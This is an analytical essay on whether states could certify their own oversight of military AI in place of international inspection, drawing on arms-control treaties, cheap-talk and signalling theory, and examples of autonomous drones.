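# Certified national oversight of military AI as a substitute for international inspection

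## What certified national oversight would mean and why it is proposed

Under certified national oversight, a state governs its own military AI and formally attests in writing to an international body that it does so. Military AI includes software for intelligence analysis, targeting, cyber defence and logistics, as well as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The state writes the rules for these systems, appoints the officials who apply them and deals with breaches. Under international inspection, by contrast, people who do not answer to the state examine its sites, records or systems.

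Certified national oversight addresses a gap in existing law, since most rules on civilian AI exclude the armed forces. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that such exemptions recur across its sample. The clearest is in the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A separate legal regime applies to such systems, often through unpublished instruments, and an unpublished rule "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, that the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue on AI governance also have mandates for non-military uses only.

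### Three strengths of certificate

The word "certified" can cover three undertakings of very different weight:

1. Reporting: the state sends the international body its rules, with the approval steps and the offices responsible.
2. Attestation: an official states on the government's behalf that it follows those rules. Where nobody outside checks, this is self-certification.
3. Outside certification: a body independent of the state examines the oversight system, meaning its laws, staff, powers and record of enforcement, and grants or refuses the certificate.

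Suppose a country requires a senior general to approve every autonomous weapon before troops receive it. Under reporting, the country would give the international body the text of that requirement. Under attestation, the defence minister would also sign a statement that every such weapon now in service had the general's approval. Under outside certification, reviewers would examine the general's oversight, possibly without ever seeing a weapon. They would check whether the general has a staff able to judge the engineering, whether a refusal actually keeps a weapon from troops, and whether the general has ever refused one.

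A treaty draft that says only "certify" leaves each party free to assume the version it prefers.

### Terms borrowed from arms control

A declaration is a state's formal statement to others of what it has, does or has stopped doing. Reports and attestations are both declarations, and a reader has to test whether the declared facts are true (correctness) and whether the state declared everything it should have (completeness). An inspector can often settle correctness by visiting the declared site. Completeness is harder to check because the declaration doesn't show where to look for what was left out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium production only after it had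 received intelligence. A defence ministry could likewise report truthfully on forty AI programmes and omit another.

That kind of intelligence comes partly from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, intercepts and other collection used to check what others declare. The same draft treaty takes its wording on these means from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required each party to use them and not to interfere with the other's. Similar provisions appear in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1996 nuclear test ban and the 2010 New START treaty.

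These tools are poorly suited to verifying oversight. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show whether a review board met or whether its objections changed anything. People who worked inside the system could provide that information. The draft treaty's commentary cites American precedents for admitting such people: a 1949 law allowed residence for up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

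*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says verification should "make it difficult to lie without getting caught". The paper assumes that the cheating state is among the most capable in the world, and it aims to make violations many times harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take over a hundred times as long.

A confidence-building measure is less ambitious than verification. It is an exchange of information or contact meant to reduce suspicion without limiting weapons. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) credits such measures with steadying expectations and preventing miscommunication about military technology. Reporting is clearly a confidence-building measure. Self-certification is harder to classify because it looks like the result of verification but gives whoever reads the certificate no better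 way to detect a lie than an ordinary exchange of information does.

### Where the parts of the idea come from

Searches of the literature found no author who proposes the whole scheme for military AI. Its parts come from several sources, and the most developed part is a civilian design.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than firms or projects. It would assess whether a state had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. On enforcement, they point to the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body on money laundering, which reviews states' statutes and also judges states against eleven practical outcomes. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, to keep technical secrets within the country. Participating states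 would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold specialised chips from those jurisdictions.

The plan excludes AI that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues exclude it because companies were doing most of the leading work: American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against an estimated $3 billion from the US government. They add that the main AI states were already discussing civilian regulation, while arms control tends to be slow and often fails. They still call military AI an urgent problem to work on in parallel, and they expect experience with civilian regulation to help with it later.

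A state that fails civilian certification loses trade. That incentive does not carry over easily to military certification, because an army that fails loses nothing comparable unless the penalty falls on the whole country. The most likely such penalty is losing access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that an international agency monitor national regimes for the largest training runs, and that states without a certified regime be denied advanced chips. Belfield has companies in mind, and accepts that the plan loses much of its appeal if the strongest systems no longer need huge, visible data centres. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists certifying national regulators among the common proposals for international AI institutions.

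Proposals for military AI are less developed. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a voluntary consortium of states to define sufficient oversight of AI-enabled weapons in terms of measured performance. National and institutional actors would handle implementation. The consortium's definition would provide a standard for certification, which the scheme otherwise lacks. The American *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) linked domestic rules to an international text by requiring military uses of AI to adhere to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had announced in 2023.

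### Treaties that exempt the armed forces but still expect care

Diplomats have faced this problem before with ships, aircraft and nuclear material. They usually exempted the military but added a sentence requiring the state to act responsibly.

MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other state ships on non-commercial service. Each party must still take measures to ensure that these ships act consistently with the convention "so far as is reasonable and practicable", while "not impairing the operations or operational capabilities" of the ships. The navy therefore judges what is practicable, and the clause does not require it to tell anyone what it decided, though outsiders can check the water for pollution. For the Royal Navy, an important reason to fit pollution-control equipment was the prospect of diplomatic incidents and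 cancelled foreign visits, but sewage plants used money that could have been spent on weapons.

Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, follows the same pattern. It makes the convention applicable "only to civil aircraft" and counts aircraft in military, customs and police service as state aircraft. States undertake to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their state aircraft. The convention's agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how states oversee civil flying, but each state decides for itself what due regard requires of its air force.

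Maluf-Mas (2025) describes how states that accepted the same "due regard" wording have interpreted it differently. American rules tell military aircraft to follow civil procedures when practicable, but let some sensitive missions disregard air traffic control if the crew can keep clear of other traffic by sight or radar. China interprets due regard as ruling out foreign military operations in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from the coast. In 2001 an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and each government blamed the other. After two Russian fighters intercepted an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and the drone crashed, Russia complained that the drone had flown with its transponder off near a zone that Russia had declared. Other governments learned from encounters like these how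 far the interpretations differed.

The closest precedent for a certificate is in the *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes* (1972), which exempts vessels and aircraft with sovereign immunity, including warships. Each party must ensure that its exempt vessels and aircraft "act in a manner consistent with the object and purpose" of the treaty. The party also "shall inform the Organisation accordingly", a duty that the MARPOL clause lacks. The later protocol, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (2016), keeps the clause and makes the International Maritime Organization the recipient of this information.

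This duty is much lighter than what the protocol requires for ordinary dumping. For that, states must report every year on the nature and quantity of the waste they permit and on the condition of the sea. They must also report regularly on their laws, their enforcement and how well the measures work, and a body of the parties evaluates these latter reports. For warships, the clause sets no form, interval or evaluation, though anyone can check whether a state's letter arrived.

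Two other provisions of the protocol may be more useful for drafting a certificate for military AI. A state may volunteer to apply the full rules to its exempt ships while remaining the only one entitled to enforce them. For its internal waters, a state may also replace the treaty's rules with its own "other effective permitting and regulatory measures". It should still report, in the sense used above, by sending the organisation information on its legislation and institutions, and it should try to provide a little evidence by supplying summaries of what went into the water.

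The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material offers less, because its protection rules cover only material in peaceful use. The preamble only records an understanding that states protect military material stringently and will continue to, and no article requires them to show that they do.

None of these clauses provides for outside certification of the military's own overseers.

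### The case for the arrangement

Nobody has argued for the full scheme, so the case for it has to be drawn from arguments for its parts. The most developed of these is about secrecy. Trager and colleagues expect that international staff who examined the most advanced developers would learn things worth stealing, such as algorithms and training methods, and that some governments would use the monitoring body to get them. States are believed to have used the IAEA in this way. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave scrutiny of developers to the home government. Their concern must apply even more strongly when the developer is an army.

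Secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing outside certification than for refusing inspection of the systems themselves. A reviewer can check whether an oversight office has the power to stop a programme without seeing the programme's code. Secrecy is still some reason to refuse certification, because a list of what the office reviewed can itself reveal sensitive information.

Another reason for the proposal is that international inspection would be hard to agree on. According to Bruun and colleagues, governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and in 2025 their experts were still divided over whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description of the subject. Inspection would need agreement on far more than that. Nuclear inspections, which many people cite as a model, also cover less than is commonly thought. Trager and colleagues point out that under the Non-Proliferation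 Treaty, IAEA inspections verify the statements of only the non-nuclear-weapon states.

Last, certified national oversight might bring in powers that would refuse international inspection. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a resolution on military AI whose main practical step was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five. States that oppose even this step are unlikely to admit inspectors. They may not sign certificates either, so the vote is better evidence that they would reject inspection than that they would accept certification. Elsewhere, states have shown some interest in modest steps. When the UN Secretary-General collected views on military AI in 2025, the priorities that states named for further talks included confidence-building measures and national regulation.

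### The case against

The main objection is that the arrangement exempts military systems, which matter most. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this, although they leave those systems out of their plan. Militaries control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, rivalry between them can be much harsher than competition between firms, and states that are behind may have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

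In another argument for verification, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) holds that states may be unwilling to limit their own advanced AI unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. On this view, a certificate that no outsider has checked would not give other states the assurance they need. Hans Blix, as head of the IAEA, compared his agency's work to a lift company's regular inspections, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible. Critics have in mind an alternative like the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which would include audits of models, information security and governance for development above a set level of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could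 pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

A more practical objection is that the limits of the exemption are unclear. ECNL (2022), a civil-society group commenting on a draft of the EU's AI Act, could not tell from the text whether the military exclusion covered systems that a company developed on its own initiative to sell to armed forces, or activities such as peacekeeping. Writing from the defence side in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, an Atlantic Council paper sponsored by the company PrimerAI, Cheverton (2025) calls such boundaries porous at best, since the same technology has both civilian and military uses. Cheverton worries that civilian rules will end up affecting defence, whereas a rival would worry that a government could remove a project from civilian scrutiny by labelling it a defence ministry project.

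Trager and colleagues separate civilian from military AI in two ways, by who builds a system and by the context in which it is used. The two tests give different results for a very common case, a commercial model that an army buys. Under the first test, the model stays within civilian certification, and the national exemption covers only what the state builds for itself. Under the second, the army's use of the model falls under the state's own rules, and the certificate has to cover much more.

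## How much a rival can learn from an unchecked statement

Suppose a defence minister certifies that every military AI system in the country has passed the required review, and that the country has no others, but no outsider has checked. If the minister would have signed the same certificate even if the claim were false, a rival government can learn little from it.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds no one, and the receiver cannot check it. Self-certification comes close to meeting this definition. A rival may still learn something from it, depending largely on what the two sides want. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally produces efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible.

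### Shared interests and vague answers

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows a fact that the receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) traces much subsequent work on diplomatic communication to this paper and its finding that messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer.

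Suppose the quality of a state's oversight lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The rival wants to trust the state as much as its oversight deserves, and the state wants 0.1 more trust than that. An exact report cannot work, because the state would add 0.1 and the rival, expecting this, would subtract it. A report with two grades does work, with "poor" for quality below 0.3 and "good" for quality above it. The rival sets its trust at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". A state at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both levels, so states below 0.3 prefer to report "poor" and states above it prefer to report "good".

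The rival could distinguish up to five grades if the state wanted only 0.02 too much trust, but could learn nothing if the state wanted 0.25 or more too much. Requiring a biased state to report a score out of a hundred under a treaty will therefore produce no more honest information than requiring a rough grade.

When two sides have identical interests, the sender can reveal everything, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explain. When their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than by ignoring the message. Rivals in military AI fall between these extremes. Neither wants a faulty system to start a war, so a rival may learn something from a claim to test weapons carefully. But each would also like to get ahead while the other relaxes, so a claim not to have built something is much harder to believe.

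### A message the sender would send anyway

Even a large shared interest may not be enough to make an unchecked statement credible. Robert Aumann showed this with a small game in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). The payoffs are below, with Aumann's abstract moves relabelled as building a secret capability and holding back. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the state whose choices label the rows.

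| | Other state builds | Other state holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **State builds** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **State holds back** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Both states do best if both hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets 0, so it should take that risk only if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 7/8. Whatever a state plans to do, it wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 9 instead of 0 if it holds back too, and 8 instead of 7 if it builds. It will therefore announce restraint either way. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hold back "conveys no information about what the players will do".

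Real people are more trusting than this, at least under some conditions. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, had 162 people in Barcelona, nearly all students, play versions of Aumann's game for money. Without messages, they chose the cooperative move 35% of the time. When one player sent a message before choosing a move, senders and receivers of cooperative messages each cooperated 94% of the time.

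The effect mostly disappeared when the sender had to choose a move before writing the message. Players then cooperated only 52% of the time after a cooperative message, and Charness found no statistically significant difference from the results without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, senders promised cooperation 80% of the time, but 90% of all moves were defections.

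Experiments with students playing for about ten dollars are weak evidence about defence ministries, but their results on timing are relevant. Messages failed when players sent them after acting, and a certificate usually comes at that stage, since the ministry either has or has not built the system by the time the minister signs. A promise made before a programme starts is more likely to work, provided that the state would rather keep it than build the system.

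### How far belief should move

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a certificate should change a rival's belief. Suppose the rival's prior belief that a state is compliant is 0.6, and that all compliant states and 90% of noncompliant states certify. Out of 100 such states, 60 are compliant and certify, 36 are noncompliant and certify, and 4 refuse. The probability that a state with a certificate is compliant is therefore 60/(60 + 36), or 0.625, which is 2.5 percentage points higher than the rival's prior belief.

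A rival would learn far more from a refusal to sign, since in this example only non-compliant states refuse. A rational state with something to hide will therefore sign.

If defectors, intercepts or journalists expose half of the false certificates and never discredit a true one, 18 false certificates remain unexposed, and belief in an unexposed certificate rises to 60/78, about 0.77. If they expose nine in ten, 3.6 false certificates remain, and belief rises to 60/63.6, about 0.94. In Aumann's game, holding back would be justified at 0.94 but not at 0.77.

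Exposure also takes time. If each false certificate has a 20% chance of coming to light every year, the rival's belief in a certificate rises from 0.625 on the day of signing to 0.77 after about three years without an exposure, and to 0.94 after about ten. This delay is a problem for software, because the ministry may have replaced the system several times before the rival has much reason to believe what it was told about the first version.

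The rival must also guess what share of lies are exposed, since it knows only about the ones that were. If it assumes 90% when the true share is 10%, it will put the probability that the statement is true at 0.94, when it should be about 0.65.

### When lying stops paying

A prospect of exposure can also discourage the lie in the first place. Let G be what a state gains from a secret capability if nobody detects it, and L what it loses if somebody does. Honest compliance counts as zero. If p is the chance of exposure, lying is worth on average:

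(1 − p)G − pL

This is negative, and lying stops paying, when p is greater than G/(G + L).

A heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of exposure. If G is 10 and the only penalty is a diplomatic protest, valued at 2, the chance of exposure must exceed 10/12, about 83%. If the penalty is losing the state's supply of advanced chips, valued at 90, the chance need only exceed 10%.

The formula assumes that a state loses its gain if it is caught lying. This assumption fits a missile base, which other states can insist on seeing dismantled, better than it fits software, which a state can copy and keep. If the state keeps G even when caught, lying is worth G − pL, and the chance of exposure, p, must exceed G/L to deter it. This raises the threshold only from 10% to 11% with the heavy penalty, but with the light penalty even certain exposure would not deter lying.

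Deterring false certificates also improves the rival's information. Suppose that outsiders expose half of the false certificates, and that fear of exposure cuts the share of non-compliant states that certify from 90% to 30%. The probability the rival should assign to a state being compliant, given an unexposed certificate, then rises from 0.77 to 0.91.

### Signals that cost something

A state can try to show that it is sincere with a costly signal, an act that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands by risking a penalty, typically public anger at home, if they break their word. They sink costs by bearing them immediately, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

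In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two more mechanisms by considering when the sender incurs a cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI. The last column of the table below tests them against the case of a secret military program.

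| Mechanism | When the state pays | Examples from CSET | Weakness against secret software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | Nobody punishes a breach that nobody sees |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | A state can afford both the facilities and the secret program |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification; accounting for chips in data centres | The accounts may leave out an undeclared data centre |
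| Reducible costs | At once, with some of it recoverable through later conduct | Investment in AI models that people can interpret | The secret program can use the same methods |

In Quek's experiments, low-cost versions of the first three mechanisms were no more credible than costless statements, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs were the exception, since even small ones increased credibility.

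*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both of Fearon's types of signal changed how members of the Israeli parliament judged another side's resolve. But resolve means willingness to carry out a threat, and everyone can see when a leader backs down from one. A certificate offers reassurance, which a state can break without anyone noticing.

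In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In their analysis, sunk costs and installment costs both fail because an aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm, so it will accept any cost the peaceful state accepts. Tied hands work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain from breaking it, and that gain could be enormous. A state's intentions may also change when it gets new leaders or new power.

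They are discussing an extreme case, in which AI gives one country a decisive advantage. An ordinary targeting or logistics system offers a smaller gain, so a matching penalty is easier to imagine. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising signals, and suggest escrow, in which the state hands over assets and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. Escrow would increase L in the calculation above but would not change p, because somebody must still establish that a breach took place before the state forfeits anything.

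### Voters, legislatures and reputation

Slantchev, a political scientist, reports the common argument that open competition between parties lets democratic leaders signal their preferences more credibly. A minister who signs a false certificate in a democracy has to worry about the opposition as well as the rival. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country benefited. But they cite a survey experiment by Takei in which audience costs did make assurances credible.

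A legislature can strengthen the commitment by putting the rule into law. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urges Congress to set a statutory minimum for human involvement in military AI. A rival can read a statute and will notice its repeal, but may not notice when a ministry changes an internal instruction. The law helps against a secret program that breaks it only if legislators can learn about classified programs, or if an official who sees the breach is prepared to report it. Both are more likely in some countries than in others, so the same certificate deserves different weight depending on which country signs it.

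Reputation can discourage lying when states deal with each other repeatedly. Trager cites Anne Sartori's argument that states keep their threats credible because they need others to believe them next time. To include this in the earlier formula, suppose that being believed is worth 1 a year to a state, and that the state values each year at 90% of the one before. If it lost that benefit from next year onwards, it would lose a total of 9. With G at 10, the chance of exposure must then exceed 10/19, about 53%, to deter a lie. A government that values each year at only half the one before would lose just 1, which raises the threshold to 91%. Reputation therefore restrains patient governments, but only when their lies have a fair chance of being exposed.

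### Disclosure that a rival can check

Since 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper on statements that come with proof, economists have studied such statements separately from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that senders in models of statements with proof can withhold information but cannot lie, whereas in cheap talk they can lie freely.

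When a state could prove the quality of its oversight but stays silent, a rival can take the silence as a sign that the oversight is poor. Suppose review boards keep records that would prove the quality of a state's oversight on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. If the rival assumes that silent states are average, at 50, every state above 50 gains by publishing its records. The remaining silent states average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and the process continues downwards. Eventually only a state at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the rival can conclude that a silent state is at 0.

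Military secrecy interrupts this process because it gives states an innocent reason for silence. Suppose that half of all states cannot publish for real security reasons, whatever the quality of their oversight. The process then stops at about 41, which is the level of trust a silent state receives. States below that level that could publish prefer to hide among those that cannot. If only one state in five had a real reason, the process would continue down to about 31. It therefore helps to agree in advance on a form of record that almost any state could release safely, since fewer states can then plead secrecy.

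Disclosure of this kind helps a rival judge whether a state's statements are correct, but hardly whether they are complete, since no record proves that the state has no other program. A state can also omit things without quite lying. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that a definition of autonomy limited to the weapon misses the software layer where the lethal decision is made. A state that used the narrow definition could publish full and truthful records of its drones and leave out the program that picks their targets.

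### Transparency against security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that letting a rival see more can be dangerous, because the information needed to verify an agreement can also help an enemy. Monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons of its own, than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than this limit allows, no agreement is possible.

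Their model makes the first requirement exact. An agreement that relies only on each side's own intelligence can hold if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the agreement creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting. W is what a cheat could expect from a conflict once armed, V is what it would get if caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. This is the same comparison as in the simpler threshold, but it adds a limit on the penalty, since a rival can threaten to withdraw no more than the benefit of the agreement.

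The model also assumes that a successful effort becomes public at once, because the newly armed state wants to bargain from its new strength. This is reasonable for a nuclear weapon but doubtful for software that breaks into networks or sorts intelligence, which may be worth more while the victim does not know about it. If success stays hidden, λ drops out of the left side, and the agreement becomes harder to sustain.

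Coe and Vaynman test the argument on several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They reached no agreement on land or air forces. Limits on those forces would have needed inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then decided it could not accept the same inspections at its own sites. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible once negotiators found a narrower method, which included a sensor at a factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

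Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because they threatened Saddam Hussein's security. Inspectors would have had to enter his palaces and question the office that guarded him while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials mistook the obstruction for proof of hidden weapons, and Iraq's 2002 declaration that it had none did not change their minds.

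Military AI is a hard case under this theory. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because ships are large and do not resemble civilian goods. Openness is also more dangerous when what is being monitored is kept alongside other secrets, as software on a military network is.

Self-certification gives up transparency to keep security, so it does not resolve the trade-off between them. The rival can detect no more cheating than it could before, so the certificate can support an agreement only where the rival's own intelligence was already good enough. Some risk to security also remains, because voluntary reports can let a reader infer things that the state did not mean to disclose, as Coe and Vaynman note.

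Outside certification might partly avoid this problem, because evidence about the oversight office could serve the same purpose as the factory sensor while revealing little about the weapons themselves. That evidence would help a rival judge how the state handles the systems that pass through the office. The rival would learn very little from it about a program that bypasses the office, and to look for one, reviewers would have to search the places the state most wants to protect.

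A trusted third party could in principle search those places and report only whether the state complied. But both sides must believe that the third party is impartial and that nobody has penetrated it, and the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that better technology, such as small satellites and AI, can make espionage more effective as well as monitoring, which would give the state under observation a new reason to refuse.

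## Choosing what to certify: safe practice or restraint

Whoever drafts a certificate must first choose what the state will assert. The state can claim safe practice, meaning that it tests, reviews and supervises its military AI, or restraint, meaning that it does not build or use a certain capability. A rival that fears accidents will want the safety claim, while one that fears losing a war will want the restraint claim and may not be reassured by the safety claim at all.

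### The two certificates line by line

A defence ministry could, for example, certify either safe practice or restraint for loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack.

| | Safety-practice claim | Restraint claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | "We test and review every loitering munition, and an operator supervises each one in use." | "We neither build nor use loitering munitions that choose their own targets." |
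| **Motive to comply anyway** | Strong in peacetime, because an unreliable drone fails in battle or hits the army's own troops | Weak, unless the army distrusts such drones or sees no need for them |
| **Gain from lying** | The time and money that testing would have cost | The weapon itself, while the rival may be going without |
| **What an observer could see** | Published rules, test ranges, some accidents | Some factories and flights, and any drones captured in war, but little of the software |
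| **What a breach would look like** | A skipped test, a reviewer who approves everything, an operator with too many drones to watch | A hidden program, a changed software setting, an attack with no operator in contact |

The earlier calculation of when a state would lie started from G, the gain from an undetected lie. For the safety claim, G is roughly c − h, where c is what the state saves by skipping the tests and h is the harm it expects to suffer from its own faulty weapons. If h is larger than c, the state has no reason to lie and will test its drones even if nobody checks. For the restraint claim, G is the military value of the weapon, so only the risk of exposure deters a lie.

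This is the argument for certifying safety rather than restraint. It depends on h staying above c.

### How far an army's interest in safety goes

Armies have good reasons to be careful with autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* lists unexpected interactions with the environment, hacking and unintended attacks among the weaknesses of autonomous systems, and notes that limits on their use often follow from limits in the technology. An army that keeps an operator in charge for these reasons would do so without a treaty.

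In war, further testing may not be worth the delay. Suppose a new drone succeeds on 70% of its missions, and six more months of testing would raise this to 90%. If the army expects to use the drone for five years, it should test first: 54 months at 90% yield more successful missions than 60 months at 70%. But if the enemy will have found a countermeasure within a year, the army does better to send the drone at once, since 12 months at 70% yield more successes than 6 months at 90%. In this example, testing increases the total number of successful missions only if the drone stays useful for more than 27 months. An army that is losing ground will also care more about the missions it can fly this month than about the total.

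Urgency can lead a military to remove the operator as well as skip the test. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed an autonomous loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. Just Security notes that it can operate where jamming cuts the radio link, and can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. A rule requiring an operator to supervise every drone may prevent drones from flying under heavy jamming.

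An arms race has a similar effect in peacetime. If each side expects the other to catch up soon, a new weapon has a short useful life, and a long test uses up much of it. A state that suspects its rival of skipping tests also has more reason to skip its own. A believable safety certificate could slow such a race, but the same suspicion gives each side reason to doubt the other's certificate.

Moreover, h includes only the harm that the state itself expects to suffer. An army will want to fix a drone that attacks its own side's convoy, but an attack on a foreign fishing boat harms the army much less, and tests designed for the army's own purposes may not detect that fault. Rivals' interests are closest on warning systems, because a false report of an attack endangers both sides. A reader of a safety certificate should therefore ask which failures the state tests for and which tests continue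 in wartime.

Making a weapon safer may also make it more usable. Suppose testing cuts a drone's rate of mistaken attacks from one in five to one in a hundred. Commanders who rarely used it before may now send it out every day, and if they use it more than twenty times as often, the total number of mistakes goes up. A rival may be right to believe the certificate and still feel more threatened, because proof that the drone passed its tests is also evidence that it works.

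In peacetime, a rival should still believe a state's safety claim more than its restraint claim, at least for faults that would hurt the state itself. The rival should believe the safety claim less as war approaches, which is when it will most want to rely on that claim.

### Why restraint is hard to show in software

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan (2026), President Biden's former national security adviser, doubts that arms control can simply be carried over to AI. Missiles and warheads have signatures that other states can detect, he writes, but it is much harder to count algorithms or work out everything a given algorithm can do. He adds that the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, whereas one AI model can both advance scientific research and help to kill people.

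A promise not to have a capability is difficult even to define. A model that recognises trucks in aerial pictures can help an army plan its supplies or choose what to bomb. The state could only promise not to use the model for bombing, and a rival would have to check that promise by watching how the state uses the model, because the model itself would be the same in either case.

Deleting software is just as hard to prove, since a copy may remain on another machine. A state that has truthfully certified that a drone cannot choose targets can give it that ability with an update the next day, without moving anything a satellite could photograph.

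According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously without the update, but armies field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon, unlike an autonomous one, as engaging only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets, coordinate as a swarm and carry out an entire mission by themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who supervises and can step in, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, a person must make the final decision on whether to attack. A state with such drones could truthfully certify that it does not use autonomous weapons, but not that it has no weapons able to act autonomously. If it began letting the drones attack without a person's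 decision, the first certificate would become false even though the drones would look the same.

Even after an attack, it may be unclear whether a state has broken its commitment. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya. The drone apparently attacked without a data link to its operator, and some analysts concluded that it was acting autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's strikes. The victims of such an attack usually cannot establish whether a person or the drone chose the target.

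Just Security gives another example that honest lawyers could disagree about. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a human selected. A state that had promised to use only semi-autonomous weapons could argue that it had kept its promise, and its rival could argue that it had not.

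Governments have not agreed on the definitions either. At UN talks in November 2026, opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to an agreement that left open whether future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered-down.
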